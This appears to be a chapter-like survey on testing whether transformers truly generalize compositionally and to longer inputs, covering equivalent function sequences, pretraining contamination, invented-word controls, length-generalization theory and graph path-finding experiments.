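Compositional splits like those of SCAN, CFQ and COGS test recombination only if the held-out combinations are new to the model. Removing a combination from the training set doesn't guarantee this. The training set may contain a different combination that gives the same results, or the held-out combination may have appeared in a pre-trained model's pretraining data. In either case, the model can score high without using the procedure under test, so researchers need to check for both before interpreting the score.

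### Different sequences, same function

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied models that apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" keeps only the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first one if there is a tie). These three functions can come in six orders:

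| Order of functions | Result for "banana" | Result for "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
| mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |

Sorting never changes the result here. If "filter" comes before "mode", the result is the most frequent vowel. If "mode" comes first, the result is the most frequent letter, but only if that letter is a vowel.

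Two sequences are composition equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. The three orders with "filter" before "mode" are equivalent for all strings. All six are equivalent for strings whose most frequent letter is a vowel, such as "banana".

Suppose a model trains on "filter, mode, sort" and "filter, sort, mode", and the test uses the other four orders. None of the four occurs in training, but "sort, filter, mode" computes a function that the model has already practised. The share of test sequences with an equivalent in training is therefore 1/4. A model that ignores the order and always returns the most frequent vowel gets this sequence right for every string. It also gets the other three right for "banana", so partial equivalence can raise a score too. (Coverage in Chang and colleagues' sense concerns interchangeable fragments of the input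 within one task, whereas composition equivalence concerns whole sequences of operations.)

The same split has another problem, which is that "filter" always comes first in training and never does in the test. Module coverage is the extent to which each function appears in the same positions, and next to the same other functions, in training as in the test. To measure a shift in coverage at one position, let pᵢ be the share of function i at that position in training and qᵢ its share in the test. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

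D = Σᵢ qᵢ × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The position-wise shift is the average of D over all positions, and the pairwise shift applies the same formula to neighbouring pairs of functions. For example, if "sort" and "filter" each fill half of the first positions in the test set, but "sort" fills 10 percent and "filter" 90 percent in the training set, then D for that position is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln(5/9), or about 0.51. D would be zero if the shares were the same in both sets.

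### From 0 to about 80 percent

Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers in two ways. Direct models learn only from the final output, while step-by-step models also learn from the output of each intermediate function. Both kinds applied familiar sequences of functions to new strings with 90 to 100 percent accuracy, so difficulty with new strings does not explain a failure on a new sequence.

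The first dataset has six functions, each of which uses a random table to replace every letter with another. No two sequences of these functions gave the same outputs on 1,000 strings. After training on a random 80 percent of the sequences, the direct models scored exactly zero on the rest, whether the sequences had two functions or six.

The researchers then added a function that returns its input unchanged. Moving this function to a different position gives a new sequence with the same result, and the direct models became nearly perfect. Benchmark designers can create such equivalent sequences by accident when they use a function that does nothing to pad sequences to the same length. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that such padding partly explains why direct models had some success on similar tasks in a 2024 study by Ramesh and co-workers.

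The second dataset has "sort", "filter", "mode" and three other string functions. Using each function once gives 720 sequences. To find equivalents, the researchers ran the sequences on 1,000 random strings and linked any two whose outputs matched at least 1 percent of the time. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed a class, and there were 14 classes. The share of test sequences whose class also occurred in training strongly affected the direct models:

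| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

One equivalent in training was evidently not enough, since a model that got every shared sequence right would have scored 50 percent in the third row. In the letter-replacement dataset, a direct model needed four or five of a class's seven members in training before it could handle the others.

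The choice of a 1 percent threshold matters a great deal. With a higher threshold, two sequences that often agree can still count as different, so one can go into training and the other into the test:

| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no shared equivalents | Accuracy with all shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
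| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The paper's figures for the top left entry range from 0.4 to 4 percent, which doesn't affect the comparison. A researcher who removed only near-perfect equivalents would have called the last split clean and reported 84 percent accuracy on new combinations.

The strict threshold holds out whole classes, which also changes module coverage, because the two classes that Pruthi and her co-workers describe in detail differ mainly in their last two functions. This change may account for some of the drop to 4 percent. The zero scores on letter replacement are cleaner evidence because the held-out sequences there were random. But those models trained for only about 20,000 to 40,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues' transformer needed far longer than that to answer new two-hop questions. The results therefore show convincingly that shared equivalents can make a model appear to recombine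 functions, but they are weaker evidence that a direct model can never learn to recombine them.

### Step-by-step models and real programs

Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of a familiar length, whether or not the training data included equivalent sequences. Seeing each intermediate output makes it much easier to learn what each function does by itself.

Accuracy still depended on module coverage, falling steadily for both direct and step-by-step models as the position-wise shift increased. Part of this drop occurred because strongly biased sampling left as few as 50 different sequences instead of 360. Compared with models trained on equally few sequences without the shift, the shifted models were still less accurate on the string functions, but the difference was smaller.

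Equivalence can also hide errors in a step-by-step model. On the string functions, the models often gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate outputs. On letter replacement without equivalents, the final answer was right exactly as often as the whole chain of outputs was. Testing whether a model follows a procedure step by step therefore requires scoring the steps as well as the answer.

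Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark based on programming-contest problems. The model reads a program and an input and has to predict the output. Each problem has solutions by several people, which may be written differently but are equivalent. They chose nine problems with six solutions each, then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that included four of the six solutions for none, five or all of the problems.

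Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when training included other solutions to the same problems, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model had not simply linked a name to an answer. Accuracy on a few problems improved even when training included no solutions to them, perhaps because the training set contained similar programs under other names.

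This is good evidence that equivalence matters outside toy tasks, but the experiment could not control the length or structure of the programs. It also assumes that Llama was not trained on this task during pre-training. The evidence for this is the model's score before fine-tuning, but that score can't show whether the pre-training data included the solutions, which come from public websites.

Pruthi and her co-workers conclude that a test sequence should count as unseen only if its overall function is new. For short programs, researchers can check this with little compute by running all the training and test programs on the same random inputs and comparing the outputs. Accuracy is worth reporting at several thresholds for this comparison, since no single one is obviously right.

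### Unseen pieces of an answer

A program can compute a new function even when every small part of it is familiar. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, used this fact to predict which test examples a model would fail. They used datasets in which a model translates a question or statement into a program, and represented each program as a tree with every function above its arguments.

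A local structure is a group of two to four connected nodes in a program's tree, such as a function and one of its arguments, or two neighbouring arguments. For example, the program for "either there are more dogs than white animals or there is a dog" has "exists" directly below "or". This pair is an unseen local structure if no training program contains it.

An unseen structure may still be easy if training contains a similar one. Two structures count as similar if they have the same shape and differ in only one label, and if the two labels occur in similar contexts. Suppose "exists" and "most" have appeared below exactly the same functions in training, but share only one of two functions that have appeared below them. The overlaps are 100 and 50 percent, so the similarity is 0.75. The predicted easiness of a program P is

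easiness(P) = min over s in P of [max over t in training of similarity(s, t)].

Under this rule, a program is as hard as its least familiar piece. A model that fits the rule is much like the swap learner, which exchanges two words only if both have filled the same gap.

When two sizes each of T5 and BART were fine-tuned on many compositional splits, all four models were right together or wrong together on 75 to 87 percent of test examples, compared with 16 to 57 percent if their errors had been unrelated. The difficulty of an example therefore depended mostly on the example and the training set, and less on the model.

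The easiness score predicted much of this difficulty. When an example that most of the models solved was compared with one that most of them failed, the solved example had the higher score 78 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the best size of local structure for each dataset. Program length predicted difficulty no better than chance. On COVR, a dataset of artificial questions about images, when a model got a program with an unseen pair wrong, its first error was usually exactly where it had to complete such a pair.

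Easiness also worked better than compound divergence for comparing whole splits. Across 124 splits of COVR, easiness had a correlation with accuracy of 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.36 for compound divergence.

Bogin and colleagues then used the rule to build harder splits. When they held out a structure and all similar ones, average accuracy on COVR was 20 percent, compared with 95 percent on ordinary compositional splits. When they kept half of the similar structures in training, the average was 93 percent. The SCAN network showed the same pattern with "around right".

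A researcher can calculate easiness before training anything. If most test programs have an easiness of 1, those programs contain no unseen local structures, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned a general rule. If easiness is very low, the test may be unfair, because the training data may not indicate the intended answer. The easiness rule ignores the wording of the question, and it was less accurate on questions written by people than on most of the artificial ones.

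### What a pre-trained model has already read

The checks so far compare the test set with training data that the researcher can inspect. Pre-training also exposes a model to a large amount of other text, which splitting the fine-tuning data doesn't control. In COGS, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, but T5's pre-training data almost certainly includes sentences that use it as an object, such as "She saw a hedgehog."

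Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky examined in 2022 the problem that a model may have seen held-out combinations during pretraining. They compare testing such a model to the wug test, in which a child hears about one "wug" and then has to name two of them. Answering "wugs" is evidence that the child has a rule for plurals, because the child has never heard the word before. If the test used "slug", the child could remember "slugs". A fine-tuning split in which some words appear in only one role can still show whether a model adapts to a new task, but that is a narrower question.

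### Invented words

The obvious remedy is to use words that the model can't have read. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky replaced the controlled words in COGS in two ways. One was to use invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that they didn't occur in T5's pre-training text. The other was to add entirely new entries to the model's vocabulary, each with its own new vector. They then fine-tuned T5 as before:

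| Form of the controlled words | All COGS generalization tests | Word in a new role | Word in a familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New vocabulary entries | 6–32% | 7–37% | 38–79% |

The paper describes the drop from 83 percent as the amount by which earlier results had overestimated T5's ability to generalize. But the last column suggests that T5's difficulty with the invented strings came from the strings themselves and not from moving them to a new role, because T5 did no better when they kept the role they had in training. With new vocabulary entries, moving the word to a new role did cause a large further drop.

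But the new entries may be unfair to a pre-trained model. In this version of the test, a small T5 scored 28 percent after full pre-training and 75 percent with none. It is more likely that fine-tuning fits new vectors badly into a network already adapted to its old vocabulary than that pre-training on a trillion words or word fragments destroys the ability to combine words. Patel and colleagues' transformer had a similar problem with "jump" until they trained only its word vectors in the second stage.

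Sun and colleagues repeated the test with invented strings on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and on SCAN's "turn left" split. Scores fell sharply for pre-trained models but not for models trained from scratch. Invented strings are therefore a useful check on any claim about new words, as long as the researcher also tests the same strings in familiar roles.

Made-up words don't make a sentence's structure new to the model. "The bahufowu on the table burned" contains an unknown word, but T5 was probably trained on thousands of sentences with the same structure.

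### Filtering out facts that occur together

Two-hop questions have a similar problem. Suppose a model has to name, without writing down any steps, the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended method is to recall the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But Johansson is an American actor, and her name often appears near "United States", so a model can answer correctly without recalling the year.

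Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as questions that a model could guess from how common an answer is. On the remaining questions, language models still showed some ability to combine facts internally, but only for certain types of question.

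Newer models can do more. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports a later test with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, because Tesla died at 86 and radon's atomic number is 86. Few people would ever have written these two facts down together. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions correctly without writing out any reasoning.

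Filtering keeps ordinary words and facts, so the model doesn't have to handle unfamiliar vocabulary. But it requires access to the pre-training text, which most companies don't publish, or to a similar collection that may lack the relevant passage. It can also miss a passage that uses a nickname or another language. Filtering rules out one direct way of getting from the question to the answer, but it can't show that the model used the intended method.

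### Test items from after the training date

If the pre-training text is unavailable, researchers can use material that people published after the model's release. Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPBENCH*, did this with procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. Their main test has 6,885 procedures, and a second set has 214 from articles created in 2026, after the release of 11 of the 12 models tested. They compared scores on the two sets after adjusting for topic and number of steps:

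| Task | Average change on the newer set, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose the last step | −1.4 |
| Choose a missing step | −0.5 |
| Find an incorrect step | −0.6 |
| Put shuffled steps in order | −8.3 |
| Write the next step | −7.5 |
| Write the whole plan | −16.2 |

Rahmani and colleagues explain why the drop of 16.2 points isn't sufficient evidence that the model had memorized articles. The newer set is small and came from a slightly different process, and its items may be harder. Its descriptions of the goal are also shorter, averaging 7.1 words rather than 10.6, which gives a model less information. When the researchers matched the length of these descriptions instead of the number of steps, the drop grew to 19.7 points. A published training cut-off also doesn't show which individual articles a model was trained on.

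The small changes on the first three tasks don't rule out memorization either. An article from 2026 can explain something that people have explained online for decades, and a new sequence of functions can compute an old result. A useful control would be to test a model trained after both sets appeared. If its scores dropped by the same amount on the newer items, those items would probably be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

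### Do the benchmarks agree?

A split can pass all these checks and still give a result that is specific to its dataset. Sun and colleagues found low agreement between benchmarks, which suggests that this is a real risk. They compared T5, BART, a transformer and two LSTMs trained from scratch, and a system with built-in grammar. Their 18 splits came from SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, a collection of database questions written by people.

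Kendall's τ measures how often two splits rank a pair of approaches in the same order. Six approaches form 15 pairs. If there are no ties, the average of 0.22 means that two splits agree on about 61 percent of these pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance and 88 percent after retraining on the same split.

Splits can disagree widely about how models compare. T5 and BART scored similarly on COGS, at 83 and 79 percent, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95 percent and BART 0.4 percent. Splits meant to test longer examples agreed with each other no better than other splits did, and their agreement averaged 0.16 across datasets. Agreement was highest among datasets written by people, at 0.54, compared with 0.22 among artificial ones.

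Only ten pairs of splits agreed closely, and five of these paired a random split with a compositional one. In those five pairs, the compositional split added little information about which approach was better, although it could still show how far each approach's accuracy fell.

Using invented words also changed the rankings. Agreement (τ) between an original split and the same split with invented words was 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery, about 0.6 on COGS and below 0.3 on "turn left". There is little evidence that controlling the words makes benchmarks more consistent, as Sun and her co-workers hoped it would. Average agreement among the affected splits fell from 0.49 to 0.41, or rose from 0.63 to 0.66 if SCAN is left out. That rise of 0.03 means little, because with six approaches, reversing the order of a single pair changes τ by 0.13. A claim that one approach recombines better than another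 therefore needs support from several datasets, even if the researchers have checked one of them carefully.

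## Holding out longer problems

Length is the easiest property of a problem to hold out. A researcher can train a model from scratch on sums of up to ten digits, test it on sums of 20, and know without checking that no test item occurred in training. The model can't answer the long sums from a memorized table of short ones, and there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many to store. Many researchers therefore treat success on longer problems as a sign that a model has learned the right procedure. It is better evidence than success on a random split, but the model may still fail on even longer problems. Failure is also hard to interpret, because it has several common causes besides a missing procedure.

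### Long inputs with short calculations

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a rule that no short test can detect. The rule accepts a string if it contains at least 2^p copies of the letter "a", where p is the number of bits the model uses for each number. A single-layer transformer can implement this rule. With p = 10, the rule rejects every string shorter than 1,024 letters, so a test that stops at 1,000 letters can't distinguish it from a rule that rejects everything.

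A long input may also need only short calculations. In column addition, the carry into a column affects the carry out of it only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 pairs of digits. Five given columns all add up to 9 in one of 100,000 cases, so fewer than one in 500 random 200-digit sums contains a run of five such columns. A model that worked out each digit from its own column and the five to its right would get every sum without such a run right.

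In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers with a letter in front of each digit to mark its place, as in a5b4 + a3b7. The models could add random numbers longer than those in training, but failed completely on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, of which 381 + 619 is a three-digit example. When carries of all lengths appeared equally often in training, the models also learned to handle longer ones. For a claim about a learned procedure, the relevant length is therefore the number of dependent steps, which can be much smaller than the number of symbols.

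### Failures with other causes

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the problem is. To check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a person can go through it and switch between "odd" and "even" at each 1. This takes more steps on longer strings, but the transformer must answer after the same number of layers. Some tasks have a parallel method that avoids this problem, but others need more computation on long inputs than any transformer can do in one pass.

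Zhou and colleagues' transformers did no better than chance on the odd-or-even task once strings were five or more symbols longer than in training. When the models wrote down the running result after each 1, most runs were perfect on 50-symbol strings after training on strings of up to about 35. So an evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the claim is about a model that answers in a single pass or one that can write out its steps.

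Models that reuse their layers can do more steps without writing them down. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports training such models on expressions in arithmetic, logic and list operations, nested one or two levels deep. The models solved every test problem at depths 3 to 30. Each depth had 100 problems, so the true error rate at any one depth could still be nearly 3 percent.

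**Position codes.** Shintani's adding model failed when given an extra zero partly because its codes for later positions were untrained. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting training examples to random places in a longer window, so that training adjusted the code for every position. Another remedy is a relative code, which represents the distance between two symbols instead of their absolute positions.

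**Learning when to stop.** A model that writes its answer one symbol at a time normally finishes with an end symbol. A model trained only on answers of up to 22 actions may stop there even if it could predict the next action correctly. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) tested the prediction of actions separately from the decision to stop by ending each answer at the correct length. It also tested models trained without an end symbol. The table shows exact-match accuracy for recurrent networks on SCAN, where the test answers were always longer than those in training.

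| Longest training answer | Model decides when to stop | Same model, cut off at the right length | Trained without an end symbol, cut off at the right length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| 26 actions | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| 30 actions | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 40 actions | 85% | 95% | 100% |

With a limit of 22, cutting answers off at the right length adds only two points, while training without the end symbol adds another 43. Learning to stop had therefore damaged the content of the answers too. Newman and colleagues found that once the end symbol became the most likely output, the network's internal state stopped moving, and it then repeated its last action or produced irrelevant ones. (Part of the improvement in the lower rows has a different cause, because longer training answers include phrases such as "walk around left thrice".)

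On a bracket-matching task with test strings about ten times longer than the training strings, networks scored 60 to 68 percent when trained with an end symbol and 86 to 98 percent when trained without one. In translation from German to English, however, removing the symbol made no consistent difference. Having to predict where the output ends is thus an important confound in artificial tasks, but there is less evidence that it matters for ordinary text. A model without an end symbol can't signal where its output ends, so it is unusable by itself, and its score measures only whether it can produce the right content.

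**Output format.** When a model writes a sum from left to right, the first digit may depend on a carry from the far right. If it writes the units first, each step needs only the current column and the previous result. With this order and the letter labels, most of Zhou and colleagues' runs were perfect on the hardest 50-digit sums after training on sums of more than 40 digits. Adding written steps does not always help, and it lowered accuracy when the task was to find the most frequent symbol in a string.

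Exact-match accuracy also falls as answers get longer, even if the error rate per symbol stays the same. A model that gets each symbol right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets 90 percent of ten-symbol answers right but only 37 percent of 100-symbol answers. Accuracy per symbol shows whether the error rate has risen.

### The same tests with different training

Details of this kind can reverse the conclusion drawn from a benchmark. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) retrained transformers on several of the datasets described earlier. They compared absolute with relative position codes and standard with universal transformers, and they varied the training time and the scaling of the position codes.

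| Test | Earlier result | Retrained standard transformer | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, answers over 26 actions | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| CFQ, longer answers | about 66% | 57% | 81% |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| String editing, longer commands | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| String editing, new pairs of functions | 72% | 87% | 96% |
| COGS | 35% | 80% | 81% |

The SCAN test uses a limit of 26 actions so that training includes all the phrases needed. With the original limit of 22, the best variant scored only 20 percent. Relative codes therefore solved most of the length problem but did not let the model build phrases missing from training.

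The two string-editing tests come from Hupkes and colleagues. The original scores looked like evidence that transformers don't combine functions freely, but training for about nine times as many passes through the data was enough to raise both scores by 15 points. Hupkes and colleagues suggested that the model stored pairs of functions as chunks. This may still describe their trained model, but it is a poor general explanation of what transformers do on this task.

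Kim and Linzen stopped training on COGS once the error on ordinary sentences levelled off. Removing this rule from the original program raised generalization accuracy from 35 to 65 percent. Ordinary examples did not help in choosing between models, because three ways of scaling the codes all reached 100 percent on them but scored 62, 78 and 80 percent on the generalization set. Changing the random seed from 1 to 2 in the original program reduced generalization accuracy to 2.5 percent.

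Csordás and colleagues recommend a separate validation set for generalization, so that researchers don't choose models by their test scores. Such a set is easy to build for length generalization, because its problems can be longer than the training problems but shorter than the test problems. Changes that greatly affected the other results had almost no effect in the MCD row, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for the low scores on the MCD splits.

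### Which tasks should extend

Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version of RASP, the language of Bruns's ReCOGS solution. In this version, called RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one but can't do other arithmetic with positions. Loops aren't allowed either. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
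2. A short RASP-L program can solve it.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but gives wrong answers elsewhere.

The conjecture fitted their experiments on seven tasks. Models generalized well on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have short programs. They did badly on ordinary addition, the odd-or-even task and copying strings with repeats. Variety in the training lengths also mattered, since a model trained to count on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all.

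The conjecture is a prediction about behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a trained network contains the short program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialized transformer mixes many computations together. The conjecture is also difficult to apply in practice, because a short program for a task may exist even if nobody has found one.

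In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the idea precise enough to prove that some tasks have no such program. They defined an idealized model, the limit transformer, that works at every length and can use positions only through a repeating pattern or within a fixed distance. If the limit transformer can do a task, an idealized learner that fits all short inputs perfectly and prefers simple models will eventually handle inputs twice as long. The limit transformer cannot copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length.

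The researchers then trained real transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They had already found programs in C-RASP, a related programming language, for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The models succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four. This strongly supports the theory for tasks of this kind. But the theory does not specify how long the training inputs must be, and it assumes a learner much better than any real training process.

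### When a finite test could cover every length

Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first bounds on how long training inputs must be for transformers with one or two layers to generalize to longer ones. They argue that a model that handles short inputs correctly will also handle a long one if some short input has nearly the same effect on the model. For example, if the answer depends only on the proportions of different symbols, a short string with similar proportions has nearly the same effect. In their experiments, the error levelled off as test inputs grew longer, and training on longer inputs lowered the level it reached.

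A result by Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, is closer to what an evaluator needs. It has three assumptions:

- The trained model is a transformer without position codes, in which each symbol can use information only from earlier symbols.
- It rounds every number to one of a fixed, finite set of values.
- A transformer of the same kind, of known size, can carry out the intended procedure.

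The theorem gives a length C, which depends on the sizes of the two transformers, the number of values and the number of different symbols. If the two transformers give the same outputs on every string of up to C symbols, they also give the same outputs on all longer strings.

The proof treats the two transformers as one machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and can never return to a state it has left. Deleting the symbols that don't change the machine's state doesn't affect its final state. So if the transformers give different outputs on a long string, they also give different outputs on the shorter string that remains after those deletions, which has at most C symbols.

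With such a theorem, a finite test could establish a procedure for every length. But even with only two symbols and C = 100, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings to test. Henry and colleagues therefore also prove a version for random samples. Let s be the number of symbols and ε the error rate on random strings of up to K symbols. If

K ≥ s × (C + ln(1/ε) + √(ln²(1/ε) + 2C × ln(1/ε))),

then the error rate on random strings with any higher length limit is below 3ε. For s = 2, C = 100 and ε = 0.0015, K must be at least 287. A perfect score on 2,000 random strings of up to 287 symbols would then support, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below 0.45 percent at every greater length limit.

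Nobody can apply this guarantee to a real model yet. The value of 100 is only an illustration, and the true C contains very large constants because computers can represent so many different numbers. Most transformers also have position codes. Ordinary addition fails the third assumption because even the more powerful limit transformer can't do it. The guarantee also holds only on average over random strings, so a model could still fail every rare, difficult one.

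The theory also bears on whether researchers with limited resources should use longer training strings or more of them. If K is below C, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many examples there are. When K is just above C, most random strings are still too short to reveal a difference. With two symbols and C = 20, raising the length of the training strings from 20 to 40 reduces the number of examples required by a factor of more than 500,000.

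There may be no way to calculate a sufficient length for a transformer that doesn't round inside its attention step, where it combines information from different positions. Yang, Bergsträßer and their co-workers prove this for transformers with only two layers, which can check whether a string encodes a whole-number solution to a given equation. On strings shorter than the shortest solution, a model that accepts only solutions behaves the same as one that rejects everything. Testing up to a sufficient length would therefore show whether the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can determine that for every equation. A bound can be calculated if the model rounds everywhere, as real computers do, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model. The example with 2^p letters shows that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

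### Adding numbers with 200 and 5,000 digits

Transformers can nevertheless add numbers much longer than those they trained on if they have suitable position codes. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives digits with the same place value the same position label, so the units digits of both numbers and the answer share one label, and the tens digits share another. Transformers trained this way on sums of up to 30 digits were nearly perfect on sums of up to 200 digits.

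Shintani tried a similar code, and it didn't help with even one extra zero. The training data may explain the difference, since Shintani's model saw only one layout and the models in *Position Coupling* trained on much longer numbers. In both cases, the designer supplies the alignment of the digits. The 200-digit result is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn to add and carry over long distances when it doesn't have to work out which digits belong together.

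Accuracy on longer problems also varies between training runs. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which some random seeds led to nearly perfect addition of 100-digit numbers and others to 0 percent accuracy at 90 digits. A single successful run shows that training can find a solution, but estimating how often it will takes several runs.

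The newest comparable result, from *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), goes much further. Several models of a design called DFST learned addition from numbers of at most three digits and reached the test's limit of 5,000 digits. For multiplication, models trained on at most five digits reached the limit of 1,000. Success depended on the training schedule, and further training did not always help. A more interpretable variant couldn't fit even small training sets of decimal problems.

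Most architectures fall far short of this range. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports training several models on sums of one to eight digits. At nine digits, one looped model scored 68 percent and an ordinary transformer 59 percent. At 32 digits, all the models averaged between 15 and 17 percent, even though the test supplied the correct earlier digits at each step.

### A curve and a control

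A single score for "longer problems" depends heavily on the maximum length tested. In the looped-transformer experiments, a test at nine digits and one at 32 would give very different impressions of the same models. It is better to plot accuracy against length, starting within the training range and continuing until accuracy collapses or testing requires too much compute. The plot should show several runs and, for tasks like addition, a separate line for problems with the longest chains of dependent steps.

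The curve also needs a control that changes the layout but not the difficulty. For 20-digit sums, the control is two-digit sums with 18 zeros in front of each number. These have the same input length, output length and positions as the real test, but the calculation is still short. For other tasks, the researcher can add neutral filler or move a short problem to a later position.

| Long problems | Short problems in the long layout | What follows |
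|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | High accuracy | The result supports the procedure up to the tested length |
| Low accuracy | High accuracy | Layout is an unlikely cause, so the model lacks the procedure or runs out of steps |
| Low accuracy | Low accuracy | The test can't show whether the model has the procedure |

In the second case, letting the model write out its steps can help separate the two explanations. In the third, the researcher should fix the position codes, the stopping rule or the output format, then rerun the test.

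## Splitting graph path-finding tasks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads. In a path-finding task, a model gets a start and a goal and has to give the path between them, or just the next node on it. A researcher can make the test differ from the training data by using longer paths, different connections, different node names or different start-goal pairs.

In some path-finding tasks, the model memorizes the edges of one fixed graph during training, like the single facts behind two-hop questions. In others, the prompt lists the graph's edges along with the question. A fair test on a stored graph can only ask for paths whose edges all occurred in training, because the model has no other way to learn them. When the prompt supplies the edges, the test can use entirely new graphs.

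| What the test holds out | What training still includes | A narrower rule that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of start and goal | Paths that overlap with the tested ones | Join stretches of familiar paths |
| Complete paths | Every edge of the tested path, one at a time | Move between nodes stored close together |
| Whole branches | Every edge of the branch, one at a time | Move between nodes stored close together |
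| Node names | The same shapes with other names | Count the edges at the start and the goal |
| Whole graphs | Other graphs from the same source | Count edges, or search only a step or two |
| Search depth | Shallower searches | Search slightly deeper than in training |
| Graph size | Smaller graphs | Search a short way, if most goals are close |

### Ten thousand paths from one node

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models on stored path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length leave one central node. One of these graphs has 10,000 paths of six nodes each, counting the shared centre, or about 50,000 nodes in total. The model is given the last node of a path (the leaf) and has to write out the path from the centre to that leaf. Only the first step requires a choice, among 10,000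 options, because each later step follows the only edge leading outwards.

The training set contained every edge as a separate two-node example, in both directions, and the complete paths to 75 percent of the leaves. The test set contained the paths to the other leaves. This is a fact-disjoint split, because the model had seen every edge of a test path but never had to combine them.

A transformer trained from random initial weights got all the held-out paths right, and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, did too. Guessing the first step at random would succeed once in 10,000 tries. On a larger graph with ten-node paths, the transformer still got 40 percent of the held-out paths completely right.

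The transformer also reached 100 percent on the 50,000-node graph when training scored only the first step. This is surprising if the model works by looking up edges, because it would have to trace four edges back from the leaf to find the right first step, with no training feedback on the steps in between. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning such a chain from its final result alone should require exponentially more training as the chain gets longer.

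### A map instead of a chain of steps

Their explanation is that the model doesn't go through the chain at all. It represents each node u as a vector Φ(u), and there are two simple ways to store the graph with such vectors. In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary labels and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. The score for answering v when given u is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

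which is high only if an edge joins the two nodes. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves form a kind of map, and the score is simply

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

Suppose all the nodes on one path have vectors close to (1, 0) and all those on another have vectors close to (0, 1). A leaf on the first path then has a score of about 1 with the first step of its own path and about 0 with the first step of the other, even though the leaf and its path's first step never appeared as neighbours in training. The model can choose the right path by comparing the leaf with the centre's neighbours, however many edges lie between them.

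Several results support this explanation. In the trained models, each leaf's vector was closer to the vector of the first step on its own path than to those of first steps on other paths. This pattern also appeared when training included only single edges. Further training on first steps alone then gave high accuracy on unseen paths. The model failed the task when its node vectors were fixed so that no map could form in them. It also did not learn the nodes of a path in order from the leaf back to the centre, the order one would expect if it were working backwards.

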